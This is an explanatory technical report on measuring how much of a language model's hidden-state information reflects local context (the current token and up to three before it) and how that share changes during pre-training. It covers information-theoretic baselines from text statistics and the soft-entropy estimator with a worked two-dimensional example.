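# Measuring how much of what a language model learns is local context, and how the share changes over pre-training

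## What is being measured: n-grams, hidden states and information

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A modern model can use thousands of earlier tokens for each prediction, but the last two or three often provide most of the useful information. For example, most people can guess the word after "the United States of" without seeing any earlier text. In this report, local context means the current token and up to three before it. Researchers want to know how much of the information inside a model concerns local context, and how that share changes during training.

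### Next-token prediction

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), opens its chapter on the subject with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". Most people would go on with "blue", "green" or "clear", and nobody with "refrigerator". A language model puts numbers on such guesses. Suppose it gives "blue" a probability of 1/4 and "refrigerator" one in a million. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so with logarithms to base 2 "blue" would cost 2 bits and "refrigerator" about 20. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is this surprise averaged over a great many tokens:

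$$\mathcal{L} = -\langle \log_2 P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) \rangle$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat instead of the bit. The loss has a floor above zero because text is not fully predictable. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes that an ideal predictor's loss equals the uncertainty that the text itself leaves about the next token. Before neural language models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated this uncertainty for English by having people play a guessing game with text. Scheibner (2025) remarks in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that training now essentially optimises performance at this game.

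A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its calculations. Training starts with random weights and changes them slightly after each batch of text to reduce the loss. Pre-training is the long first stage, on general text, before developers tune the model for conversation or reasoning. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every position in each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the vector without using information from other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the 7-billion-parameter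 version of OLMo 2, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a passage of 512 tokens produces 16,384 hidden states. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final hidden state at each position.

An embedding depends only on the current token, so anything a hidden state contains about earlier tokens must have come through attention. A trained model normally runs without randomness, so the input up to a position fully determines the hidden state there. It is therefore reasonable to ask which part of that input determines it.

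### N-grams and counting

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens: a unigram is one token, a bigram two, a trigram three and a quadgram four. An n-gram model predicts by counting. To find the probability that "to" follows "want", one counts how often "want to" occurs in a body of text and divides by how often "want" occurs:

$$P(\text{to} \mid \text{want}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{want to})}{\text{count}(\text{want})}$$

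Jurafsky's lecture slides use real counts to estimate bigram probabilities for the word after "want", giving 0.66 for "to", 0.0065 for "chinese" and 0.0011 for "english". Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is 0.000031 for "I want english food". A unigram model ignores context and uses each token's overall frequency. A trigram model uses the two preceding tokens, and a quadgram model uses three.

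Most combinations never appear in the data, which is a problem for counting. In the same slides, "food" has probability zero after "to" because the pair does not occur in the data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible bigrams and about six billion billion possible quadgrams, and any real corpus contains only a tiny fraction of the quadgrams. A wider n-gram takes in more context but leaves fewer examples of each case to count. This limits every method that uses n-grams as a reference for measurement, including the methods for hidden states.

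Work on next-token prediction and work on hidden states count n-grams differently. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one, so its context is one token wide. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which searches for the parts of a transformer that make such predictions, uses "bigram" in this sense. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) labels each hidden state by the tokens that end at its position, so its bigram label is the current token plus the one before it. Its narrowest label, the current token alone, already contains all the context a bigram model uses. Comparing results across the two kinds of work therefore requires shifting n by one.

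### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before one sees its value. If $Z$ takes the value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, then

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains, on average, after one has seen another variable $X$:

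$$H(Z \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\, H(Z \mid X = x)$$

Mutual information is the drop from one to the other, and so the amount that $X$ reveals about $Z$:

$$I(Z;X) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

Conditional mutual information is what a further variable $Y$ reveals to someone who has already seen $X$:

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) = H(Z \mid X) - H(Z \mid X, Y)$$

Adding the last two equations gives the chain rule, on which the hidden-state measurement rests:

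$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y \mid X)$$

To illustrate the rule, suppose the hidden state falls into one of four regions, A to D, and the text ends in one of four equally likely ways.

| Last two tokens | Probability | Region of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| to run | 1/4 | A |
| the run | 1/4 | B |
| to set | 1/4 | C or D, equally often |
| the set | 1/4 | C or D, equally often |

All four regions are equally likely overall, so $H(Z)$ is 2 bits. The current token removes 1 bit of uncertainty because it halves the possibilities, with "run" meaning A or B and "set" meaning C or D. The previous token distinguishes A from B when the current token is "run", but doesn't help distinguish C from D when the current token is "set". The remaining uncertainty is therefore 0 bits half of the time and 1 bit the other half, or 0.5 bits on average. This means the previous token removes a further 0.5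 bits, and by the chain rule the two tokens together account for 1.5 of the 2 bits.

The current token explains 50% of the total, the previous token adds 25%, and the remaining 25% is the residual. Since the input determines the hidden state, the residual in this toy case must come from tokens further back. Perhaps the model places texts about tennis at C and texts about mathematics at D.

The order of the terms affects each token's share because neighbouring tokens in real text carry overlapping information. Someone who has seen "Angeles" can guess that "Los" came before it, so "Los" adds almost no information, although it would provide a lot on its own. The chain rule assigns the overlap to whichever variable comes first, which here is always the current token. The previous token can therefore have a small share even when the hidden state contains a lot of information about it.

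Conklin and colleagues apply the same division to real models, out to the quadgram. (Their printed chain rule has $X$ where it needs $Z$ on the left-hand side, which is worth knowing for anyone checking the derivation.) In the notation used here, the share that belongs to the n-th token back is

$$\phi(n) = \frac{I(Z;\, x_{t-n+1} \mid x_t, \dots, x_{t-n+2})}{H(Z)}$$

and at $n = 1$ the numerator is plain $I(Z; x_t)$. Real hidden states do not come sorted into regions A to D, so the study estimates the entropies with soft entropy, which assigns each vector in graded shares to fixed random reference directions.

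### Four questions about locality

"Local information" can refer to four different things, and evidence about one can easily pass for evidence about another.

- How much of the predictable structure of text is local? This is a question about language, whatever network one uses to study it. The measurement is how far the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and how much of that fall the nearest tokens account for.
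- How much of the information in hidden states is local? The chain-rule split answers this one. Its denominator is the entropy of the hidden states, so a bit that does nothing for prediction counts as much as a bit that improves it.
- How closely do the model's outputs match n-gram predictions? Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, correlate the probabilities that models assign to words with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, and find that the closest match moves to longer n-grams as training goes on. Nothing in the comparison requires opening the model up.
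- Which weights produce n-gram-like predictions? *Bigram Subnetworks* isolates sets of weights that make bigram predictions, some of them smaller than 0.2% of the model.

The answers can differ for the same model on the same text. Suppose a model has just processed "I want tea. You want tea. They want". The hidden state at the final "want" may well record the previous token, "They", and a probe, a small model trained to read a property out of hidden states, could then recover it. Bigram counts like those in Jurafsky's slides put most of the probability after "want" on "to", but a good model will put most of it on "tea", because "tea" has followed "want" twice in the passage. So the hidden state can contain the full local context even when the output departs from the bigram statistics.

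Such gaps arise because a hidden state feeds the prediction at its own position, but later positions also draw on it through attention. Conklin and colleagues point out that errors on later tokens therefore also shape it during training. Some of the information it contains may help predict a token fifty positions later without affecting the next prediction. However, any information about the context that the output reveals must be present in the final hidden state, because the model computes its output from that state.

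An untrained model is a more extreme case. Its embeddings are random, but each token has a different one, so the embedding identifies the current token. The model therefore contains local information before it can make useful predictions. A high local share at an early checkpoint doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about local context.

The weights that produce bigram predictions can apparently also stay in place, and stay important, after the model's outputs have stopped resembling those of a bigram model. *Bigram Subnetworks* finds its small sets of weights in fully trained models of up to 1 billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues' measurements indicate that, by that stage, outputs have already moved away from the shorter n-grams they matched earlier.

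### The models that make the subject possible

Studying how a model changes over pre-training requires intermediate checkpoints, because the final weights don't show the order in which the model learned things. Few developers publish these checkpoints, so the work relies heavily on four families of models.

Pythia is the one built for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on each of two versions of the same dataset, and released 154 checkpoints for every model. They saved the weights at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the first eleven checkpoints fall within roughly the first 1.1 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the run. All the models trained on the same version of the dataset saw the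 same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at the same step cannot come from the data.

Pythia's weakness is its short training runs, at about 300 billion tokens. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on between 4 and 6.6 trillion tokens depending on model size, and Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints along with the training data. Conklin and colleagues concentrate on this family. Its successor, OLMo 3, comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of pre-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report the release of all intermediate checkpoints, but the public ones do not seem to cover the earliest part of training. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*,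 studied when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia this starts before about 100 million tokens. They could not see the start in OLMo 3 because no checkpoint that early is public.

The same gap is worse in SmolLM2. Its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, according to Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*. For the smallest model, the checkpoints in Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M Intermediate Checkpoints* are 240,000 steps apart, or about 250 billion tokens. A Pythia run would be more than four-fifths complete by the first checkpoint, which comes long after anything that happens in the first billion tokens.

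Researchers can instead train their own models. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small ones and saved 73 checkpoints of each, which let them compare transformers with two other kinds of network on identical data. But these models have fewer than 200 million parameters and were trained for only 4,000 steps. The largest model in the four public families has 32 billion parameters, so these checkpoints cannot show whether larger models develop in the same way.

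## Setting the baseline: how much of the predictable structure in text is local

A measurement might show that the last two tokens account for half of the information in a model's hidden states. Whether that is a lot depends on how much those tokens help to predict the text. If they supply nine tenths of the information useful for predicting English, the hidden states contain an unusual amount of distant context, but if they supply only one tenth, the information in the hidden states is disproportionately local.

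The comparison can only be rough, because the two shares have different denominators, but a percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. The text also stays the same during training, so it cannot cause a change between two checkpoints.

### What one more token of context is worth

Write $H_n$ for the uncertainty about the next token that remains once one knows the $n$ tokens before it. $H_0$ is the unigram entropy, where one knows only how common each token is. The value of the n-th token back is the drop in uncertainty that it brings:

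$$g_n = H_{n-1} - H_n = I(x_{t+1};\, x_{t-n+1} \mid x_t, \dots, x_{t-n+2})$$

This is the chain rule from the previous section, with the next token in place of the hidden state. The drops add up to the total drop, so dividing each by the total gives its share. No drop can be negative, since an ideal predictor can always ignore a token that doesn't help.

For letters, simple counting gives the first few values. Shannon published such a series in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), for an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. He used a guessing game to estimate the uncertainty that remains after about 100 characters of context.

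| What the predictor knows | Bits per character | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (27 equally likely symbols) | 4.76 | | |
| Letter frequencies (unigram) | 4.03 | 0.73 | 21% |
| One earlier letter (bigram) | 3.32 | 0.71 | 21% |
| Two earlier letters (trigram) | 3.1 | 0.22 | 6% |
| About 100 characters | 1.3 | 1.8 | 52% |

The guessing game only narrows the last value to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The table uses 1.3, and using 0.6 would raise the last row's share to 60%.

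Letter frequencies and two letters of context thus provide a little under half of the gain. But letter frequencies are not context, and if we exclude them, the two previous letters account for 34% of what context contributes. The "local share" of the same text therefore depends on whether the baseline already includes letter frequencies.

Two letters are also less than half of a typical token, so much of what the table's last row covers, such as the rest of the current word and the word before it, is local for a language model. A comparable table for language models has to use tokens, and counting no longer works at that scale.

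Estimates of how predictable words are can be badly wrong, as *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) shows. It estimates the uncertainty about a word, given the three words before it, at 3.46 bits on the One Billion Word corpus and only 1.50 bits on the much smaller Penn Treebank. The best language models of the time reached 4.55 and 5.96 bits per word on the same corpora. The paper treats the gap as room for language models to improve, but for the Penn Treebank, the size of the corpus seems a likelier cause. Most three-word sequences in a small corpus occur only once, so the word that follows them looks certain, which lowers the estimate.

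A more recent series has the same problem. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, took 4,096-byte samples from Wikipedia in six languages and found that the uncertainty per byte falls from about 5 bits for single bytes to under 1 bit for runs of eight. But a sample of that length contains only about 4,096 runs of eight bytes, so an estimate from plain counts cannot exceed $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits for a whole run. The first byte accounts for about 5 of those bits, which leaves about 7 at most for the other seven bytes. Because the values fall from each byte to the next, the eighth can be at most about 1 bit, so the sample size alone guarantees the reported drop if the estimates come from plain counts.

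The alternative is to use a trained language model's predictions. The model's code length $L_n$ is the average number of bits needed to store the next token using the model's probabilities, given $n$ tokens of context. $L_n$ can never fall below $H_n$, so a better model gives a tighter upper bound on $H_n$.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used this method on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on more and more text, and the code lengths for short contexts approached a fixed curve. The early part of the curve follows a power law, $L_n \propto n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ about 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText.

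The exponents imply how much each additional token of context reduces the code length. On WikiText, a second token lowers it to 83% of its value with one token of context, a third to 75% and a fourth to 69%. If the fit holds as far as 16 tokens, the next twelve together lower it to 48%. Each of those twelve tokens contributes much less than the second, but together they contribute 21 points, two thirds as much as the 31 points from the second, third and fourth.

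### The curve out to 10,000 characters

Scheibner, with Lindsay Smith and William Bialek, followed the code length much further. They used four models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained on part of DCLM, a public web dataset. Their own model was trained on at most a hundredth as much text as any of the others and accepts at most 2,048 tokens.

The texts came from nine collections. The largest is C4, a filtered scrape of more than 365 million web documents. The others are English Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia, BBC news, a set of stories, summaries of those stories, analyses of them, and two poetry collections. The BBC articles are dated, so researchers can test a model on news published after its training data ended.

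The main curve averages the code length at each position over 30,000 C4 documents of at least 4,096 tokens, with up to 100 characters removed from the start of each document. The models tokenize text differently, so the curves measure length in characters. An OLMo 2 token covers 4.79 characters of C4 on average.

At 100 characters, the code lengths lie within the bounds from Shannon's game. Shannon thought that the uncertainty levelled off around that length, but the code length on C4 keeps falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the limit of the measurement. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agree almost perfectly. The home-made model does somewhat worse, but its curve has the same general shape.

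The models disagree most below 100 characters. Four tokens cover about 19 characters, so the baseline is least certain at the widths that n-gram labels use. Scheibner and the other two physicists suggest this happens because the training loss adds up code lengths over thousands of positions, so a model can do well overall while missing some of the structure at the start of a sequence. In a training sequence of 4,096 tokens, only one position has a single token of context.

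It is unclear whether the curve levels off above zero. Scheibner sees no plateau on C4 and notes that the data fit an old conjecture under which the uncertainty eventually falls to zero. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* fits the same curves with a floor above zero, at 0.72 bits per character for OLMo 2 on C4. In that fit, ten times as much context removes about three quarters of the remaining uncertainty above the floor. The fit is very good over most of the range, but at the longest contexts the Llama and Qwen curves are still falling while the fitted curves have nearly flattened. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so scaling at finite lengths may not show the eventual behaviour. Because nobody knows the value for unlimited context, a ledger should state the context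 length used for its "full context" row.

Part of the evidence for the decline doesn't rely on language models. The physicists also counted pairs of characters at a given distance in C4 and Wikipedia and computed their mutual information directly. Counting works here because there are about a billion samples and only 93 distinct characters. Most of the dependence disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but a small remainder extends over thousands. In C4, this remainder falls off slowly, roughly as distance to the power −0.12.

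That remainder could arise even if individual distant words don't matter. A long text might just make its topic, author or style easier to identify, and a better idea of the topic improves every later guess a little. In the theory in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, for example, each document follows its own variant of a shared grammar, which the reader gradually infers. Scheibner considers both a similar explanation and direct dependence between distant characters, either of which would produce a slowly falling curve.

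The same curves also change shape during training. Scheibner measured the home-made model at roughly equal intervals through its run of 47,471 steps. Code lengths at short contexts quickly approached their final values, while those at long contexts improved much more slowly. The effect is small and comes from one model, measured at intervals too wide to show the earliest steps. But it is a change in predictive gain on real text, so it gives a reference for similar changes in hidden states.

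### How many predictions need a long context

An average code length doesn't show how many individual predictions benefit from distant text. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, approached this by shortening the context of one prediction at a time. They define the minimal context length of a token $t$ as the smallest number of preceding tokens from which a model predicts it both correctly and confidently:

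$$\mathrm{MCL}(t) = \min\{\ell : t \text{ ranks first given the last } \ell \text{ tokens, and } p_1 - p_2 \geq 0.2\}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Suppose the next word is "neighbour". With 32 tokens of context, a model gives "neighbour" 0.45 and "friend" 0.35, so its first choice is correct but not confident enough. With 48 tokens it gives 0.60 and 0.25, so the minimal context length is 48. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 or 0.05 does not change the overall pattern.

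The study used Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The shorter texts were Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia, cut to 1,000 tokens. The longer texts were US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The researchers took 100 documents from each collection and 100 positions in each document, and widened the window from 32 tokens in steps of 16 or 64. They hid the text before the window by blocking attention to it, which kept every token's position number unchanged.

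About 75–80% of the predictions needed no more than the last 32 to 96 tokens. With Llama 3, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% of predictions in government reports, and the last 64 were enough for 81% in news articles and 78% in Wikipedia. The pattern also appeared in seven other languages, in Python code, and in medical and mathematical texts. It was similar for tokens that start a word and tokens that continue one, so splitting words into pieces apparently doesn't explain it.

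These percentages apply only to tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently. Without this filter, tokens the model can't predict could be mistaken for tokens that need more context. But the filter also removes every token for which the text allows several good options, and any token that depends on a detail 5,000 tokens earlier if the model fails to use that detail. The 75–80% is therefore probably too high an estimate for text in general.

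A second measure shows roughly how much the definition matters. Vakilian and colleagues looked for the shortest context at which the model's whole probability distribution, rather than just its prediction of the actual next token, comes close to the one it produces with full context. At the same window sizes, only 36% of predictions meet this condition for government reports, 45% for news and 32% for Wikipedia. The filter doesn't account for all of the difference, because matching a whole distribution is also harder than getting one token right. In the example above, more context could keep shifting probability between "friend" and "neighbour" long after "neighbour" had become the most likely word.

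The smallest window in the main experiment is 32 tokens, eight times the width of a quadgram, so most of the study's "short context" counts as longer context in this report. The results put a limit on how often distant text matters, but they include no figure for bigrams or trigrams.

### Why most predictions are local and the curve still falls

Vakilian and colleagues count predictions, but a code length is an average in bits, so a few predictions can keep it falling after most have stopped changing.

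Their own results suggest how small that number is. In the longer documents, the number of predictions with minimal context length $\ell$ falls roughly as $\ell^{-b}$, with $b$ between 1.5 and 2, so the share that needs more than $\ell$ tokens falls as $\ell^{-(b-1)}$. If 25% need more than 96 tokens, between 2.5% and 8% need more than 960. If 5% of all tokens each gain 2 bits from text that far back, the average gain is 0.1 bits per token, or about 0.02 bits per character. A gain this small is detectable in an average over 30,000 documents, though few readers would notice it.

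In Scheibner's results, two changes contribute about equally to the fall in average entropy as context grows. A larger fraction of tokens becomes almost certain, perhaps including a character's surname once the story has used it several times, and uncertainty about the other tokens slowly declines. These small, widespread declines may also explain why whole distributions take longer to settle than first choices do.

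Bits are a better unit than the number of predictions when comparing with hidden states, because the chain-rule split also divides an amount of information. Eighty per cent of the predictions in a text can be local without eighty per cent of the information being local.

### What the baseline depends on

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, determines the starting loss from which gains are measured. Uniform guessing has a loss of 16.6 bits per token with OLMo 2's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and 8 bits with single bytes, so the gain from learning simple frequencies depends on a design choice. Changing the vocabulary size immediately changes the unigram entropy, which is an upper bound on the entropy for any wider n-gram (*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, 2025). Converting to bits per character makes totals comparable, but a window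 of three tokens still covers different amounts of text under different tokenizers. The amount can also depend on the language, since eight bytes contain eight English letters but fewer than three Hindi characters, each of which takes three bytes.

Genre also makes a large difference. For OLMo 2, the fitted floor is 0.69 bits per character on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry, where the code length seems to reach a real plateau. Scheibner cautions that such gaps may partly reflect what the models saw in training. Outside ordinary prose, the local share varies even more. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared a bigram predictor over bytes with a transformer that had trained only on artificial sequences and had to learn each kind of data from context. The bigram predictor achieves 66% of the transformer's improvement over uniform guessing on source code, 82% on symbolic music and 99% on DNA. A stronger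 model would lower these shares because it would find more structure that the bigram predictor misses.

The choice of model as yardstick matters for the same reason. In *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023), larger versions of GPT-2 give lower entropies for the same newspaper text. The fitted floors for Scheibner's four models on C4 range from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character. (These come from the fitted values per token, since three rows of the printed per-character column appear to be out of order.) Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, separate a model's loss into the uncertainty that the context leaves and the model's own error, $L_n = H_n + D_n$. The measured value of a token is then

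$$L_{n-1} - L_n = g_n + (D_{n-1} - D_n)$$

A model that handles very short contexts badly has a large $D_{n-1}$ there, which makes the next token of context look more valuable than it is. Shi and colleagues found this problem in RecurrentGemma-9B, whose loss at very short contexts was far higher than that of two other models.

The error can also grow with distance. When Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens, adding context lowered the loss on new text only up to a point, then raised it. The best context length increased with the amount of training data. An early checkpoint may therefore gain nothing from distant context that a fully trained model would use, so the baseline should come from a strong, fully trained model, on the same text and with the same tokenizer as the checkpoints under study. For the shortest contexts, n-gram counts from a very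 large corpus are a useful check.

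## Estimating the information in hidden states and splitting it by context width

The entropies in the previous section describe tokens, which come from a finite vocabulary. A hidden state is a vector of several thousand real numbers, and two hidden states from different texts are almost never identical, so nearly every one occurs only once. Applying the chain rule to hidden states therefore requires first turning them into something with a usable probability distribution.

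Conklin and colleagues avoid differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, because it has no lower limit and changes with the scale of the vectors. Doubling every number in a set of 4,096-dimensional hidden states would add 4,096 bits, although the states would be no easier or harder to tell apart. Calculating differential entropy also requires a formula for how the states are distributed, which nobody has. The usual alternative is to sort the vectors into a finite number of categories and compute the ordinary entropy of the categories.

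### Why binning and clustering do not scale

The most direct way to sort vectors is to cut the range of each dimension into intervals, or bins. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby did this in 2017 with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They turned a vector of 16 numbers into a string of 16 symbols, then counted the strings. Conklin and colleagues explain that binning multiplies the memory needed by the number of bins. In OLMo 2 32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, a single text of 512 tokens produces about 168 million numbers. With 50 bins, that becomes 8.4 billion, or about 34 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

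The method would fail even with more memory. With 50 bins in each of 5,120 dimensions, there are so many possible strings that almost every hidden state would get its own. The estimated entropy would then be the logarithm of the number of states in the sample, for any model at any checkpoint.

Conklin's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Information Structure in Mappings*, initially avoided this problem by computing the entropy of each dimension separately and averaging the results. That worked for small transformers with up to 256 dimensions. But two groups of states can overlap on every dimension and still be well separated in the full space, and averaging over dimensions misses that separation.

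Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov used k-means clustering in 2019, because binning was already impractical for a transformer with six layers of 512 dimensions. K-means finds a set of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one, and the entropy is calculated from the share of vectors in each cluster. Conklin and colleagues accept that this gives robust estimates. But the centres have to be found before any vectors can be assigned, so the text has to go through the model twice. OLMo 2 32B would also need a separate clustering for each of 64 layers at about 150 checkpoints, or about 9,600 in total. And since the centres would move from one checkpoint to the next, part of any change in the entropy could come from the change in clusters.

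### Soft entropy

Conklin introduced soft entropy in a thesis chapter written with Kenny Smith. The method fixes its categories at random before any text goes through the model. Each category is a direction in the space of hidden states, and every hidden state belongs partly to all of them. For a layer whose hidden states have $d$ numbers, the steps are as follows.

1. Divide each hidden state $z$ by its length, so that it becomes a point $\bar z$ on a sphere of radius 1.
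2. Draw $m$ reference directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ uniformly at random from the same sphere. One can do this by drawing $d$ numbers from a normal distribution for each direction and scaling the result to length 1. Conklin and colleagues use $m = 100$.
3. Take the cosine between the hidden state and each reference direction. Since both have length 1, this is just their dot product.
4. Turn the cosines into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax with temperature $\varepsilon$:

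$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\bar z \cdot w_i / \varepsilon)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\bar z \cdot w_j / \varepsilon)}$$

5. Average the shares over all $N$ token positions in the sample, which gives one probability for each direction: $p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_z q_i(z)$.
6. Compute the Shannon entropy of these probabilities and divide it by $\log m$, the largest value it can take:

$$H(Z) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i$$

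7. Repeat this for every layer and average the results.

The result is close to 1 if the hidden states spread evenly over all directions, and lower if they concentrate in a few. Because the directions don't depend on the data, one can process the text one batch at a time, adding each batch's shares to a running total and then discarding its hidden states.

Even in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hundred directions are enough to give similar shares to hidden states that point in similar directions, and mostly different shares to states that point in different directions. Almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to a given state, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, but two states that point in similar directions still have similar lists of 100 small cosines.

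### Setting the temperature

The temperature controls how widely each state is shared among the directions. At a very high temperature, each direction gets about 1/100 of every state, so all states look alike. At a very low temperature, each state is assigned entirely to its nearest direction, as in ordinary binning.

No single temperature suits every model, because typical cosines get smaller as the dimension grows. In the thesis, Conklin multiplied all cosines by 100, equivalent to a temperature of 0.01. The scaled cosines have a typical size of about 9 in the smallest Pythia model used, which has 128 dimensions, and about 1.4 in the largest, which has 5,120. Each state in the largest model therefore spreads its shares much more evenly. The thesis reports that entropy per layer rises with model size in Pythia, but the fixed temperature would raise it even if the models had learned the same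 things. Conklin considered the per-layer figures unsuitable for comparing models of different widths, and compared 32-dimensional pieces of the hidden states instead.

Conklin and colleagues replaced the fixed temperature with one calibrated to each model. Averaging softmax shares blurs the hidden states, so even if they all pointed in exactly the same direction, they would look like a small cloud around it. This cloud follows the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Its distance from an even spread over the whole sphere is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. No set of hidden states blurred by the same amount can be further from an even spread. In the estimator, the distance from an even spread over $m$ directions is at most $\log m$. The calibration chooses the temperature that makes these two maxima equal.

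In high dimensions the divergence of the cloud is about $1/(2d\varepsilon^2)$, so the condition is

$$\frac{1}{2d\varepsilon^2} \approx \log m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d \log m}}$$

with a natural logarithm. For 100 directions this gives 0.0051 at 4,096 dimensions and 0.0046 at 5,120. Dividing a typical cosine, $1/\sqrt d$, by this temperature gives $\sqrt{2\log m}$, or about 3.0, whatever the dimension. A single state therefore spreads its shares about equally widely in a narrow model and a wide one.

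The approximation is good enough for a first attempt. For their results, Conklin and colleagues used tighter upper and lower bounds on the divergence, because the exact formula contains Bessel functions that are numerically unstable in high dimensions. They chose the smallest temperature at which the upper bound does not exceed $\log m$. They calculated this once per model, so all checkpoints of a model share a temperature.

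### A worked example in two dimensions

All the numbers in this example are invented. It has eight two-dimensional hidden states and four reference directions, which point right, up, left and down. A real run would draw the directions at random. The approximation above does not hold in two dimensions, so the temperature is set to 0.2 to keep the arithmetic easy.

The first hidden state is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). Its cosines with right, up, left and down are 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6. Dividing these by 0.2 gives 4, 3, −4 and −3, whose exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 0.02 and 0.05. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 74.8, gives 0.73 for right and 0.27 for up. Left and down get less than 0.001 each, shown as 0 in the table.

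| | Text ends in | Hidden state | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | along the river bank | (4, 3) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | along a river bank | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 | fish at the bank | (8, 6) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | work at the bank | (4, −3) | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | turned off the light | (−4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 6 | turned off the light | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
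| 7 | at the red light | (3, −4) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 8 | at the red light | (6, −8) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| | Average | | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The entropy of the bottom row is 1.87 bits. Four directions allow at most 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.94.

State 3 is twice as long as state 1 but gets the same shares, because the first step discards length. The estimator therefore misses any information that a model stores in the length of its hidden states. Conklin and colleagues defend this by noting that cosine measures are standard in language processing and citing work suggesting that length mainly reflects how frequent a word is. Keeping length is also less practical. Conklin tested a version that does so by using ordinary distance, and it was four times slower and much less memory-efficient. It would also require knowing how far the hidden states extend before placing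 the reference points.

### Grouping the states by their last tokens

To find how much a label reveals about the hidden states, one averages the same shares over only the positions with that label. Conklin and colleagues label each position in four ways, by its current token and by its last two, three and four tokens. They call this back-off, after a technique from n-gram modelling in which a model uses a shorter n-gram when it has never seen the longer one. In their version, each width has its own labels and its own estimate, with no switching between widths or mixing of them.

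At every width, the measurement uses one hidden state per position, the one at the current token. A wider label only divides these states into finer groups. For example, all the states labelled "the bank" also belong to the larger group labelled "bank".

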